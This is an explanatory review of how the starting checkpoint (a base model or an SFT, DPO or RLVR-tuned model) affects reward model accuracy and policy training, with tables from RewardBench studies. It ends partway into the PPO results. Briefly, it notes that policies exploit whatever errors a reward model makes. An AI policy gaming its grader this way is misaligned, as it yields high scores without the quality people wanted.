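# Do instruction tuning and safety tuning help or harm later reward model training?

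## How a language model becomes a preference grader

A reward model is a language model that developers have retrained to score answers. It takes in a request and a candidate answer and outputs one number, which should be higher the more people would like the answer. Companies and research groups use these scores to train chatbots, pick the best of several drafts and filter training data. To build a reward model, they start from the saved weights of an existing language model, called the starting checkpoint. This can be a raw model that only continues text, or a model already trained to follow instructions, please human raters and refuse dangerous requests. Developers usually choose the second kind, but that does not show whether the extra training makes the grader better or worse.

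"Grader" here means any model used to judge which of several answers is better. Some graders are reward models, and others are ordinary chatbots asked to pick the best answer. Earlier training affects the two kinds differently.

### The stages of training

Developers first pretrain a network on an enormous amount of text, teaching it to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI whose data and checkpoints are public at every stage, and whose pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Pretraining produces a base model, which contains a lot of knowledge but answers questions badly. For example, a base model might continue the prompt "What is the capital of France?" with "What is the capital of Germany?", because lists of questions are a common kind of text (Lambert,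 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

Instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning or SFT, keeps the next-token objective but trains the model on requests paired with good answers. Developers compute the loss on the answer alone, so the model gets better at answering but not at writing questions. They also wrap each exchange in a fixed template, with special markers that show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. The datasets have grown over time. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used about 13,000 prompts at this stage to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used around a million examples, and the Instruct version of Olmo 3 used 2.15 million.

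Preference optimization works from comparisons. Somebody, a person or another model, marks which of two answers is better, and developers push the model towards the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) they do this by way of a reward model. The model in training, known as the policy, writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the policy from drifting too far from its instruction-tuned starting point. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and adjusts the policy on the pairs themselves. It leaves an implicit score behind, as Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, spell out:

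score = β × log(probability of the answer under the tuned model ÷ its probability under the model before DPO)

where β is a constant that sets how strongly DPO holds the model to its starting point. So a chatbot that went through DPO is already a grader of sorts, before anyone adds anything to it.

Ouyang and colleagues note that developers can repeat the RLHF cycle by collecting new comparisons on the latest policy and training a new reward model on them. If developers initialize the new reward model from that policy, they start from a checkpoint that an earlier reward model helped to shape.

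The newest stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *OLMo-Detect* (2026) defines RLVR as replacing the learned reward model with a fixed, rule-based check, such as whether a mathematics answer matches the correct one or code passes its tests. Training aims to maximise the expected reward from that check. Tülu 3 used only about 10,000 prompts. The reasoning version of Olmo 3 used roughly 100,000, and its developers added some chat prompts graded by a language model, so even this stage can mix rule-based checks with a model's judgements.

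Refusal training is harder to place because it often isn't a separate stage. Ettinger and colleagues mixed their safety data into the other stages. Three safety datasets supply about 110,000 of the 2.15 million instruction-tuning prompts for Olmo 3 Instruct, or 5%, and about 27,000 of its 260,000 DPO prompts, or 10%. Ouyang and colleagues told labelers to put helpfulness first during training and left the harder trade-offs for later work. Comparing a base model with a released chatbot can't isolate the effect of safety tuning on a grader, because instruction-following and refusals change at the same time. Only an experiment that adds or removes the safety data alone can separate them.

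Not every developer follows the order above. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, went through large-scale RLVR first and then a round of supervised tuning on about 800,000 examples. In several of the 2026 recipes that Lambert describes, developers train specialist models and then distil them into one. Kimi K3 used nine specialists, and DeepSeek V4 used more than ten. Post-trained models therefore have very different training histories, so a result from using one chatbot as the starting checkpoint may not hold for another.

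### Replacing the words with a number

A language model ends in a layer that turns its internal state into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. To make a reward model, Ouyang and colleagues removed that layer from their instruction-tuned model and trained the rest to output a single number. Huang and colleagues, who reproduced an early OpenAI pipeline in the open, attached a new linear layer with random weights and ran the request and the answer through the model. The new layer produces a number at every token, but only the number at the marker that ends the text is used as the score. In one of their examples, the first token of an answer gets −4.87 and the end marker gets 0.65, so the answer's score is 0.65.

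The new layer has one weight for each dimension of the model's internal state, or a few thousand in a typical model. The other weights, usually billions, come from the starting checkpoint, which is the basic reason to expect earlier training to matter. Developers then adjust all the weights on preference data, but according to Lambert they most often make only one pass through it, to avoid overfitting. One pass may not erase the effects of earlier training.

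The preference data consist of a request, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. Ouyang and colleagues had labelers rank between four and nine answers to each prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt, over 33,000 prompts. To turn pairs into a training signal, developers borrow a statistical model of contests that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives each competitor a positive strength p, and the chance that A beats B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two:

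P(A beats B) = p(A) ÷ (p(A) + p(B))

If each strength is written as e raised to a score r, the expression simplifies to

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid squashes any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Training then minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice people really made:

loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

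Suppose a reward model gives the chosen answer 2.0 and the rejected one 0.5. The difference is 1.5, which the sigmoid converts to a probability of 0.82, and the loss is 0.20. If the labeler had preferred the other answer, the same scores would give a probability of 0.18 and a loss of 1.70, and training would push the higher score down and the lower one up strongly. Adding 10 to both scores would change neither the probability nor the loss, because the difference would still be 1.5.

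A score of 12.0 means nothing by itself because the zero point is arbitrary. Ouyang and colleagues set it by shifting the scores so that the labelers' own demonstrations averaged 0. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes a score as a preference signal, not necessarily a calibrated probability that the answer is correct.

### Asking for a verdict in words

A prompted judge keeps its original final layer. The user gives it judging instructions, the request and two candidate answers, and it replies in text. A widely copied prompt that Lambert reproduces tells the judge to compare the answers, ignore their length and order, give a short explanation, and finish with a letter for the winner or a tie. *GRAM* (2025) describes a standard reward model as a scoring function trained on the pairwise loss above, and a generative one as a model that predicts a label token, such as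 the name of the better answer.

A prompted judge depends almost entirely on its earlier tuning, because all its grading relies on its ability to follow instructions. A base model given the same prompt may just continue the text unless the user includes some worked examples. A reward model doesn't need to follow instructions, since its scoring layer outputs a number whether or not the underlying model can hold a conversation. Earlier tuning can still affect a reward model, but only through the weights that preference training starts from, and that training overwrites some of the effect.

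*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which presents a collection of human comparisons, reports training conventional reward models from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model from Meta. Training a grader that writes a critique before it gives a score failed from the same chat model and worked only from a related model that already had reasoning training. This is not a clean experiment, because the two starting models also differ in size (70 billion parameters against 49 billion), but the result also fits the idea that a grader that writes critiques depends more than a conventional reward model on what its starting checkpoint can already do.

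### How researchers test graders

Agreement with human raters is an obvious but noisy measure of a grader. The labelers who trained InstructGPT agreed with each other only 73% of the time. Reward models trained on some of those labelers' choices predicted that group's choices with 72% accuracy and other labelers' choices with 70%. When a grader agrees with raters about as often as they agree with each other, this measure can show little further improvement.

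*Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) introduced RewardBench partly to get around this. Each item has a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer, and the chosen one is better for a checkable reason, such as a bug in the rejected code. The grader is correct on an item if it scores the chosen answer higher, so random guessing gets 50%. The items cover easy chat, harder chat with trick questions, safety and reasoning, along with some older preference test sets. Of the 740 safety items, 250 are harmless requests that contain alarming words, and the chosen answer to these is the one that helps.

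*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder version of RewardBench. In five of its six domains, each prompt comes with one good answer and three bad ones, which lowers the expected score from random guessing to 25%. About 70% of the prompts are real user requests that had not appeared in other tests. Models score around 20 points lower on it than on the original.

| Domain | Prompts | What makes the good answer good |
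|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | It has no factual errors |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | It obeys an exact constraint, such as avoiding the letter u |
| Math | 183 | It reaches the correct result |
| Safety | 450 | It declines a request that a model should not fulfil |
| Focus | 495 | It answers the question that the user asked |
| Ties | 102 | Several answers are correct, as with "Name a color of the rainbow" |

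The overall score is an unweighted average of the six domains, so one Ties prompt counts nearly five times as much as one Focus prompt, and a large gain on Ties alone can raise the total. Each Safety item, as Malik and colleagues describe it, compares one refusal with three answers that comply. A grader that always preferred refusals would do very well on these items, but it would lose points on the 250 harmless requests in the original RewardBench.

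Prompted judges complete RewardBench 2 twice, first picking the best of the four answers and then rating each answer separately. Malik and colleagues report each model's higher score, which slightly inflates the judges' results.

### What "help or harm" can mean

The simplest way to judge whether tuning helps or harms is to compare accuracy, or how often reward models built on the tuned checkpoint and the base model pick the right answer. Most published comparisons measure accuracy, and Malik and colleagues found that the starting checkpoint affects it.

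Two graders can be equally accurate and make different mistakes. One might favour long answers and the other refusals, and a benchmark average would hide the difference. Some biases come from the preference data. Ettinger and colleagues saw that model judges tend to prefer longer answers, so they had to limit the length gaps in their pairs. Other biases may come from the starting checkpoint, as Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly favour text generated by their own starting model.

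Most reward models exist to train a policy. During training, the policy produces its own answers, many of them unlike anything in a benchmark, and it will exploit whatever errors the grader makes on them. Malik and colleagues concluded that benchmark accuracy is a prerequisite for good RLHF but does not guarantee it. The same earlier tuning could well improve a reward model's accuracy but make it worse for training a policy, so the claim that tuning "helps reward models" is ambiguous between these two effects.

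Forgetting is the loss of an ability during later training on something else. In an early example, InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on some reading comprehension and translation tests after RLHF, and mixing pretraining text back into the training greatly reduced these losses. Negative transfer occurs when earlier training leaves a model worse at a later task than it would have been without that training. In its strict form, the claim that tuning harms reward models is a claim of negative transfer. Forgetting does not prove negative transfer, because a model can get worse at translating French and still become a better grader.

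Calibration is the match between the probabilities a model gives and how often it turns out to be right. If a well-calibrated reward model gives 0.82 to a large set of preferences, people agree with about 82% of them. Calibration is separate from accuracy. In the worked example, multiplying both scores by 10, to 20 and 5, would leave the same answer ahead but raise the implied probability from 0.82 to 0.9999997. Scaling every score this way would not change the grader's accuracy on RewardBench.

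## Training the same reward model from different checkpoints

OpenAI's work on summarization established the practice of building reward models from tuned models. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained language models of 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters to imitate people's summaries of Reddit posts. They used these supervised models to write the first summaries that people compared, and then as the starting checkpoints for both the policy and the reward model. When they tested what makes a reward model more accurate, they varied only the number of comparisons and the size of the model. Doubling the data raised accuracy by about 1.1%, and doubling the model size raised it by about 1.8%.

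Stiennon and colleagues tested whether a supervised model could rank summaries without reward training, using the probability it assigned to each summary as a score. On summaries from policies trained with human feedback, this score agreed with people's choices no more than half the time, while the reward models agreed 62% of the time. So if supervised tuning helped the reward model, it wasn't because the supervised model's probabilities already ranked summaries well.

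Two years later, OpenAI compared starting points and reported the result in half a sentence in an appendix. Ouyang and colleagues describe their general method as starting the reward model from the instruction-tuned model, but the final InstructGPT reward model started from a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 that they had tuned on nine public language datasets, such as reading comprehension tests. They kept this start "mostly for historical reasons" and found similar results from plain GPT-3 and from their instruction-tuned model, though they give no scores. Their preference set was large, so training could have made up for a poor start. Their reward models also predicted labelers' choices almost as often as labelers agreed with each other, which left little room for a better start to improve the results.

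*Llama 2* (2023) describes two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, both initialized from chat checkpoints. Meta did this so that the reward models would have the same knowledge as the chat model, because otherwise they might favor hallucinations. For example, if the chat model invents a plausible date for an obscure battle, a reward model with no information about the battle can only judge the answer by how confident it sounds. This is a good argument for giving the reward model and the chat model the same pretraining. It is a weaker argument for starting from the chat checkpoint instead of its base model, since both contain what the model learned in pretraining.

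A year later, Meta did the opposite and trained the Llama 3 reward model on top of the pretrained checkpoint. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) doesn't explain the change where it describes this step.

### What developers start from now

Most recent reward models start from a chat model. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) trained three Llama Instruct models and several of Alibaba's Qwen3 models on the same 26 million preference pairs. Its version of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 84.1, the highest in the RewardBench 2 ranking that Malik and colleagues published. According to *AdaJudge* (2026), two older Skywork reward models that are still common baselines also came from chat models, Google's Gemma 2 27B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Smaller projects do much the same. *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation* (2026) uses Qwen2.5 Instruct models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters,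 plus Gemma 2 2B.

Some researchers still follow the 2020 recipe. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on the Quality and Detectability* (2025) used Meta's original Llama 7B because it had not gone through RLHF. The study tuned the model on example answers and started the reward model from the result.

Few developers say whether they tried a base model first, but Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) do in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. While building a 70-billion-parameter reward model at NVIDIA, they found in early tests that Llama 3.1 70B Instruct worked better than the base version, though they don't report by how much.

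Current practice is harder to survey because papers often use "base model" to mean the starting checkpoint, whatever training it has already had. The tutoring paper calls its Instruct models "pretrained base models". *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) lists ten high-ranking public reward models, but its "base model" column gives only the family, Llama 3 or Gemma 2, so it doesn't show which ones started from chat versions.

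### One lineage and 6,766 preference pairs

*A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues, 2025) isolated the effect of the starting checkpoint by training reward models from 40 chat models of 0.5 to 10.3 billion parameters with the same preference data and training procedure. About half of the top 30 reward models on RewardBench in December 2024 came from the Llama 3 family, and the researchers wanted to know whether Llama 3 was a good default. It was decent, but replacing the Llama model with the best model of similar size improved the score by between 3% and 14%, and Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models consistently beat their Llama counterparts.

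They then compared training stages using the Llama 3.1 8B base model and five checkpoints derived from it. Three are Tülu 3 checkpoints, which its developers released after SFT, after DPO and after RLVR. The other two are Meta's Instruct version and Hermes 3, a Nous Research chat model trained with SFT and DPO.

Ahrabian and colleagues used human preference comparisons collected by Wang's team at NVIDIA. Usually three to five people judged each pair, and Wang's team removed pairs on which the judges disagreed strongly or had no overall preference. This left a small, clean set of 6,766 training pairs and 352 validation pairs. Ahrabian and colleagues made one pass through the training pairs in batches of 64, or about 106 updates. They tried ten learning rates for each checkpoint, saved the model every 20 updates, and kept the version that did best on the validation pairs. Searching separately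 for each checkpoint makes the comparison fairer, because a learning rate that suits a base model may be wrong for a heavily tuned one.

These are the RewardBench scores of the resulting reward models:

| Starting checkpoint | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B base | 93.9 | 53.7 | 64.7 | 79.1 | 72.9 |
| Tülu 3 after SFT | 95.3 | 70.8 | 84.9 | 85.8 | 84.2 |
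| Tülu 3 after DPO | 94.7 | 69.1 | 82.3 | 80.1 | 81.6 |
| Tülu 3 after RLVR (final) | 93.3 | 65.6 | 83.5 | 78.5 | 80.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 95.3 | 68.2 | 84.6 | 84.7 | 83.2 |
| Hermes 3 8B | 95.5 | 71.3 | 83.8 | 74.0 | 81.1 |

Every reward model trained from a tuned checkpoint scored at least 7 points higher overall than the one trained from the base model. SFT alone added 11.3 points, removing about 42% of the errors. The paper reports this gain as 15.5% because it divides by the base model's score. Safety and Chat Hard account for roughly four fifths of the improvement. Scores in the easy Chat category barely changed because they were already above 93 from every starting checkpoint.

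Ahrabian and colleagues attribute the gains in Safety and Chat Hard to the large number of safety examples and complicated conversations in post-training data. That seems plausible, because a general-purpose set of under 7,000 comparisons probably contains few examples that show when a refusal is better than a helpful answer. A reward model that starts from a base model therefore has little to learn this from. The gains may also arise because tuned checkpoints have already been trained on the chat format, while a base model has only about 100 updates to learn both the format and the preferences. The experiment can't distinguish between these two explanations.

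Reward models trained from later checkpoints scored lower than the one trained from the SFT checkpoint, by 2.6 points for the DPO checkpoint and 4.0 points for the final RLVR checkpoint. Reasoning fell the most, from 85.8 to 78.5. Ahrabian and colleagues suggest that the later stages concentrate on alignment with human preferences and slightly degrade other abilities. The fall in Reasoning surprised them because RLVR is supposed to improve mathematics, but they note that only 31% of the category's items test mathematics, while 69% test code. However, Wang and colleagues explain that RewardBench normally gives mathematics extra weight so that it counts as much as code. If Ahrabian and colleagues used the normal scoring, the small share of mathematics items explains less of the fall than they suggest.

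The table shows little evidence of negative transfer. On Reasoning, the reward models trained from Hermes 3 (74.0) and the final Tülu 3 model (78.5) scored lower than the one trained from the base model (79.1). The final Tülu 3 model also led to a score 0.6 points lower than the base model's on easy Chat. In every other comparison, the reward model trained from a tuned checkpoint scored higher than the one trained from the base model.

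The large gaps are too big to be noise. For example, the 20-point difference in Safety between the base and SFT starts corresponds to about 150 of the 740 items. The smaller gaps could be noise. The 1.4-point difference in Safety between the SFT start and the final Tülu 3 start is about 10 items, and the table has no error bars. Picking the best saved version by its accuracy on 352 pairs adds more noise, since the margin of error on that many pairs is nearly 5 points either way. Ahrabian and colleagues acknowledge that a larger preference set might change the results, and say they lacked the resources to try one.

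### The same question with 350,000 pairs

Malik and colleagues trained 120 reward models while building RewardBench 2, using two preference datasets. The Tülu 3 preference mix has 270,000 pairs in which GPT-4o chose the better answer. The other dataset has 80,000 pairs that Skywork's developers selected from existing collections. Together, the two datasets contain about 52 times as many pairs as Ahrabian and colleagues used.

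They also varied the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. One pass is the convention, but eight of the eighteen best models in their comparison were trained for two. For each combination of checkpoint and preference data, they report the best run. The table below gives the RewardBench 2 scores for models trained on both preference sets combined. The last column is a simple average of the five published scores other than Ties.

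| Starting checkpoint | Factuality | Instructions | Math | Safety | Focus | Ties | Average | Average without Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B base | 72.0 | 36.2 | 61.2 | 82.7 | 83.2 | 54.1 | 64.9 | 67.1 |
| Tülu 3 after SFT | 73.3 | 38.8 | 57.9 | 89.8 | 88.9 | 60.6 | 68.2 | 69.7 |
| Tülu 3 after DPO | 75.2 | 38.8 | 62.8 | 86.0 | 85.5 | 64.0 | 68.7 | 69.7 |
| Tülu 3 after RLVR | 76.4 | 40.0 | 61.7 | 86.4 | 84.8 | 62.8 | 68.7 | 69.9 |
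| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 74.3 | 44.4 | 61.7 | 89.6 | 90.7 | 76.4 | 72.8 | 72.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B base | 69.9 | 36.2 | 68.3 | 83.1 | 80.8 | 71.1 | 68.2 | 67.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 74.7 | 44.4 | 71.6 | 79.8 | 81.4 | 87.6 | 73.3 | 70.4 |

Every tuned checkpoint again produces a better reward model than its own base model does, this time in two model families. But SFT adds only 3.3 points over the Llama base model, or about 9% fewer errors, whereas Ahrabian and colleagues found 42% fewer. Meta's Instruct model gains 7.9 points over the same base, and Qwen Instruct gains 5.1 over Qwen base.

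About half of the gain from the two Instruct models comes from Ties. Results in this domain also depend on how far apart the scores are, so it measures something closer to calibration than the other domains do. Without Ties, Llama Instruct is still 5.1 points ahead of its base model, but Qwen Instruct is only 2.7 ahead. The overall average therefore overstates how much instruction tuning helps with picking the right answer.

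Malik and colleagues conclude that abilities from post-training carry over to the reward model. The comparison between Tülu 3 and Llama Instruct supports this, because both come from the same base model but produce reward models that differ by around 4 points. The gap persists at 70 billion parameters, where reward models from Tülu 3 SFT and Llama Instruct scored 72.2 and 76.1. They also note that a reward model trained from Qwen Instruct is unusually good at grading mathematics, better even than their reward models from 70-billion-parameter Llama checkpoints. Most of that advantage comes from before post-training. A reward model trained from the Qwen base model already scores 68.3 on Math, against 61.2 for one from the Llama base model, and Alibaba's instruction tuning adds only 3.3 points, or six problems out of 183.

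The choice of model family can matter as much as tuning. A reward model trained from the untuned Qwen base model scored 68.2, the same as one trained from Tülu 3 SFT.

The better starting checkpoint differed between the two experiments. Ahrabian and colleagues got a slightly better reward model from Tülu 3 SFT than from Llama Instruct, by 1.0 point, while Malik and colleagues found Llama Instruct better by 4.6 points. A developer also can't choose a checkpoint by reward model accuracy alone, because the reward models trained from Llama Instruct worked poorly when used to train a Tülu 3 policy.

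### Do DPO and RLVR undo some of the benefit?

Ahrabian and colleagues found that the stages after SFT made Tülu 3 a worse starting point. With both preference sets, Malik and colleagues found that the later stages made it very slightly better. Their results on each preference set separately complicate this further:

| Starting checkpoint | Tülu 3 pairs only | Skywork pairs only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
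| Tülu 3 after SFT | 63.5 | 66.7 | 68.2 |
| Tülu 3 after DPO | 62.0 | 66.0 | 68.7 |
| Tülu 3 after RLVR | 62.5 | 65.2 | 68.7 |

On either set alone the SFT start wins by between 0.7 and 1.5 points. On the combined set it loses by half a point.

These differences are too small to support strong conclusions. Malik and colleagues repeated some training runs with the same settings, which shows how much scores vary by chance. Two reward models trained from the SFT checkpoint with the same data, learning rate and number of passes scored 60.0 and 59.1. Two from Llama Instruct scored 72.9 and 71.9. Scores vary even more with training choices. Across nine combinations of learning rate and number of passes, reward models trained from the SFT checkpoint on the Tülu 3 pairs scored between 49.8 and 63.5. With both preference sets, the reward model from the RLVR checkpoint scored 64.8 after one pass and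 68.7 after two.

The comparison also favours the SFT checkpoint, because Malik and colleagues did most of their early tuning on it and then reported the best run from each checkpoint, which gave it more chances at a high score. This could easily account for its lead of around a point on the separate preference sets. On the combined set, the DPO checkpoint's advantage comes entirely from Ties, and the RLVR checkpoint keeps a negligible lead of 0.1 or 0.2 points on the other five domains. The sensible reading is that DPO and RLVR made no detectable difference to overall accuracy.

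This doesn't explain why the drop was larger in the other experiment, at 2.6 points after DPO and 4.0 after RLVR. Coding may be part of the reason. About half of the drop came from the Reasoning category, which consists mostly of coding items, and RewardBench 2 has no coding domain. If later tuning made Tülu 3 a worse starting point for judging code, Malik and colleagues' averages would not reflect most of that decline.

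The amount of preference data could matter too. With only about 106 updates, a reward model stays close to its starting checkpoint, so training has little chance to undo any harm from DPO or RLVR. Training on 350,000 pairs can undo more of it. Nobody has tested this by training reward models from the SFT, DPO and RLVR checkpoints on increasing amounts of the same data, which would take fairly little compute.

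The two studies may agree on the narrower point that reward models started from later checkpoints do worse on Chat Hard and on Focus, which Malik and colleagues designed as an improvement on Chat Hard. With both preference sets, the Focus score falls from 88.9 when training starts from the SFT checkpoint to 85.5 from DPO and 84.8 from RLVR. With the Skywork pairs alone, it falls from 93.7 to 89.3 and 86.3. In Ahrabian and colleagues' results, Chat Hard falls from 70.8 to 69.1 and 65.6. Perhaps the later stages do make a reward model easier to fool with a fluent answer to the wrong question. But with the Tülu 3 pairs alone, Focus rises by about a point, and a second pass through the Skywork pairs raised the SFT-started model's Focus score from 82.6 to 93.7, a bigger change than any difference between stages.

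Training on the same preferences twice, first with DPO and then as a reward model, doesn't seem to help. Tülu 3 had already used the same preference mix for DPO. On the Tülu 3 pairs alone, the reward model trained from the DPO checkpoint scored 1.5 points below the one trained from the SFT checkpoint.

### Safety scores from stage to stage

Malik and colleagues say that most domains improve from the SFT start to the DPO and RLVR starts while Safety gets worse, matching the chat models' own abilities. Their results support this on one of three datasets. If the pattern were general, it would matter to anyone who reuses a heavily tuned chatbot as a grader. The bottom row of this table comes from Ahrabian and colleagues and uses the original RewardBench, so its absolute scores aren't comparable with the others.

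| Preference data | SFT start | DPO start | RLVR start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 pairs | 81.1 | 81.3 | 81.8 |
| Skywork pairs | 88.0 | 90.4 | 89.3 |
| Both | 89.8 | 86.0 | 86.4 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 84.9 | 82.3 | 83.5 |

When the reward model is trained on the Tülu 3 and Skywork pairs together, its Safety score is 3.8 points lower starting from the DPO checkpoint than from the SFT checkpoint, a difference of about 17 prompts out of 450. With the Tülu 3 pairs alone, the score barely changes, and with the Skywork pairs alone, it rises.

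Even the rise in Safety score on the Skywork pairs depends on the choice of SFT run. The published comparison uses the run with two passes because it had the best overall score, and it got 88.0 on Safety. The same setup with one pass got 91.1, higher than both later checkpoints, so a comparison using that run would show a fall.

Qwen is the only family in which starting from the chat model gave a lower Safety score than starting from the base model, 79.8 against 83.1. When Malik and colleagues trained from Qwen Instruct on the Tülu 3 pairs, Safety was 88.0 after one pass and 78.4 after two, a drop about three times the gap between the base and chat starts. The chat model's lower score could therefore come from the number of passes or from chance as easily as from Alibaba's post-training.

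The improvement from the Llama base model to its tuned descendants is much better supported. It appears in both studies for every tuned checkpoint and ranges from 3.3 to 20.2 points. On RewardBench 2, it could come simply from scoring refusals higher. The original RewardBench includes harmless requests, so a reward model that always scored the refusal higher would get only about 66%. The reward model trained from the base model scored 64.7%, while the one trained from the SFT checkpoint scored 84.9%, so the latter must have judged many of the harmless requests correctly too.

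None of this shows that refusal training in particular was responsible, because neither study trained a version without the safety data.

### How much preference data can make up for

The three comparisons of base and tuned starting checkpoints suggest that earlier tuning matters less when there is more preference data. Starting from an SFT checkpoint added 11.3 points with 6,766 preference pairs and 3.3 points with 350,000. OpenAI had at least 200,000 pairs, before removing ties, and saw no real difference. This makes sense if instruction tuning mostly teaches things that a large preference set also teaches, such as the chat format and when to refuse. But there are only three comparisons, and they used different models and tests, so the trend could be a coincidence.

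The starting checkpoint still affects a reward model's performance after training on a very large dataset. The Skywork developers trained all their models on the same 26 million pairs, but on RewardBench 2 their reward model from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 84.1 and the one from Qwen3 8B scored 78.4. These checkpoints differ in family as well as tuning, so the 5.7-point gap can't be attributed to instruction tuning specifically.

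The quality of the preference data can matter as much as the starting checkpoint. Wang and colleagues report that reward models trained from Llama 3 70B scored below 60% on Chat Hard with any of three older preference datasets, and above 80% with HelpSteer2, the predecessor of the data that Ahrabian and colleagues used. That gain of more than 20 points is larger than the 17 points that SFT added in the same category.

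The SFT and DPO checkpoints also differ in training data, not only in method. Tülu 3 was trained on one collection of examples during SFT and a different one during DPO, so if the DPO checkpoint makes a better or worse starting point, the cause could be the method or the new examples. The stages are even harder to separate in Meta's Instruct model. To build their instruction-tuning data, the Llama 3 developers typically generated 10 to 30 answers to a prompt and had a reward model pick the best. They then filtered for quality using both reward model scores and ratings from Llama 3 itself. Meta's SFT data therefore already reflects much of what the grading models score highly, which might be one reason why Llama Instruct is such a good starting point. Other possible reasons are the mix of subjects, with about 15% code and 21% reasoning and tool use, and the repeated rounds of training. Published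 results don't separate the effects of these factors.

The evidence on training stages is also narrow. All the results for reward models trained from DPO or RLVR checkpoints come from Tülu 3, except those for Hermes 3, which has no SFT-only version in the comparison. All the base models with published scores have 7 or 8 billion parameters. Both studies are from the first half of 2025 and use models from 2024, and there seems to be no replication from 2026. Olmo 3 would be a good candidate for one because it has public checkpoints at every stage.

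### Starting from a model that already grades

Developers can also add an extra stage of training before reward model training. Wang and colleagues had two kinds of label for the same answers: helpfulness ratings from 0 to 4 and choices between pairs. They first trained Llama 3.1 70B Instruct to predict the ratings, then trained it on the pairwise comparisons. With the standard pairwise loss, the extra stage raised the RewardBench score from 91.5 to 92.7. It also raised the score by 1.5 and 1.0 points with two other versions of the loss that account for how strongly people preferred the better answer. Wang and colleagues suggest that the extra stage helps because a model that can already predict helpfulness starts pairwise training with a lower loss.

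The reward model with the extra stage was also trained on more labels, so the additional labels, rather than the order of training, may explain the gain. With the standard loss, Safety rose from 90.5 to 93.7, but Reasoning fell from 97.9 to 95.4.

Other developers build on a finished reward model. *AdaJudge* describes URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B as an extension of Skywork's Llama reward model, with a new scoring layer that estimates several qualities of an answer and its own uncertainty. URM scored 73.9 on RewardBench 2, compared with 73.1 for the Skywork model.

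*Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) adds a pretraining stage designed for graders, in which the model learns to tell the outputs of different policies apart. Unlike SFT, DPO and RLVR, which teach a model to write answers, this stage teaches it to compare them. The developers then tune the model on human judgements. When they skipped the new stage and kept everything else the same, the reward model was less accurate and worse at training policies.

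## Whether a more accurate reward model trains a better policy

Malik and colleagues trained their most accurate reward models in the Llama 3.1 8B family from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Using these reward models to train a Tülu 3 policy improved it by at most 2.3 points, while less accurate reward models from the policy's own lineage improved it by about 6 points. The Llama Instruct reward models were the best in the comparison at picking good answers out of a batch from this policy, so they weren't bad at judging its answers.

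### Picking answers and training on them

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N sampling. A language model writes N answers to the same prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. The language model doesn't change. Only the ranking matters, so the same answer is chosen whether it wins by 0.01 or by 10.

Malik and colleagues had Tülu 3 8B SFT write 16 answers to each prompt from seven test sets covering mathematics, code, factual recall, reasoning and following instructions. They then measured how well the model would have done if each of 113 reward models had picked its answers. The results correlated with RewardBench 2 scores at 0.87, so benchmark accuracy is a good guide to how well a reward model picks answers. They chose a fairly weak model because stronger chat models got so many of the 16 answers right that the choice of reward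 model made little difference.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is one of the reinforcement learning algorithms for RLHF, and it changes the policy itself. It tries to maximise

average score − β × average of log(probability of the answer under the current policy ÷ its probability under the starting policy)

The second term penalizes drift from the starting policy, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Unlike best-of-N sampling, PPO depends on the size of the gaps between scores, because a small gap may not outweigh the penalty.

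### Seventeen PPO runs

Malik and colleagues ran PPO with 17 reward models, starting each run from Tülu 3 8B SFT and using prompts from the Tülu 3 preference mix. They used only reward models with the same tokenizer as the policy, which ruled out Qwen. The starting policy averaged 54.1 on nine test sets. Tülu 3 8B DPO, which was trained on the same preference mix, averages 60.3.

The table groups the 17 runs by starting checkpoint and preference data. The last two columns are averages over different test sets, so they can't be compared with each other.

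| Reward model's start | Preference pairs | Runs | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 SFT | Tülu 3 | 6 | 49.8–60.0 | 48.0–53.6 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Tülu 3 SFT | Both sets | 1 | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tülu 3 after RLVR | Both sets | 2 | 64.8–68.7 | 51.7–52.4 | 59.8–59.9 |
| Tülu 3 SFT | Skywork | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tülu 3 | 1 | 69.4 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
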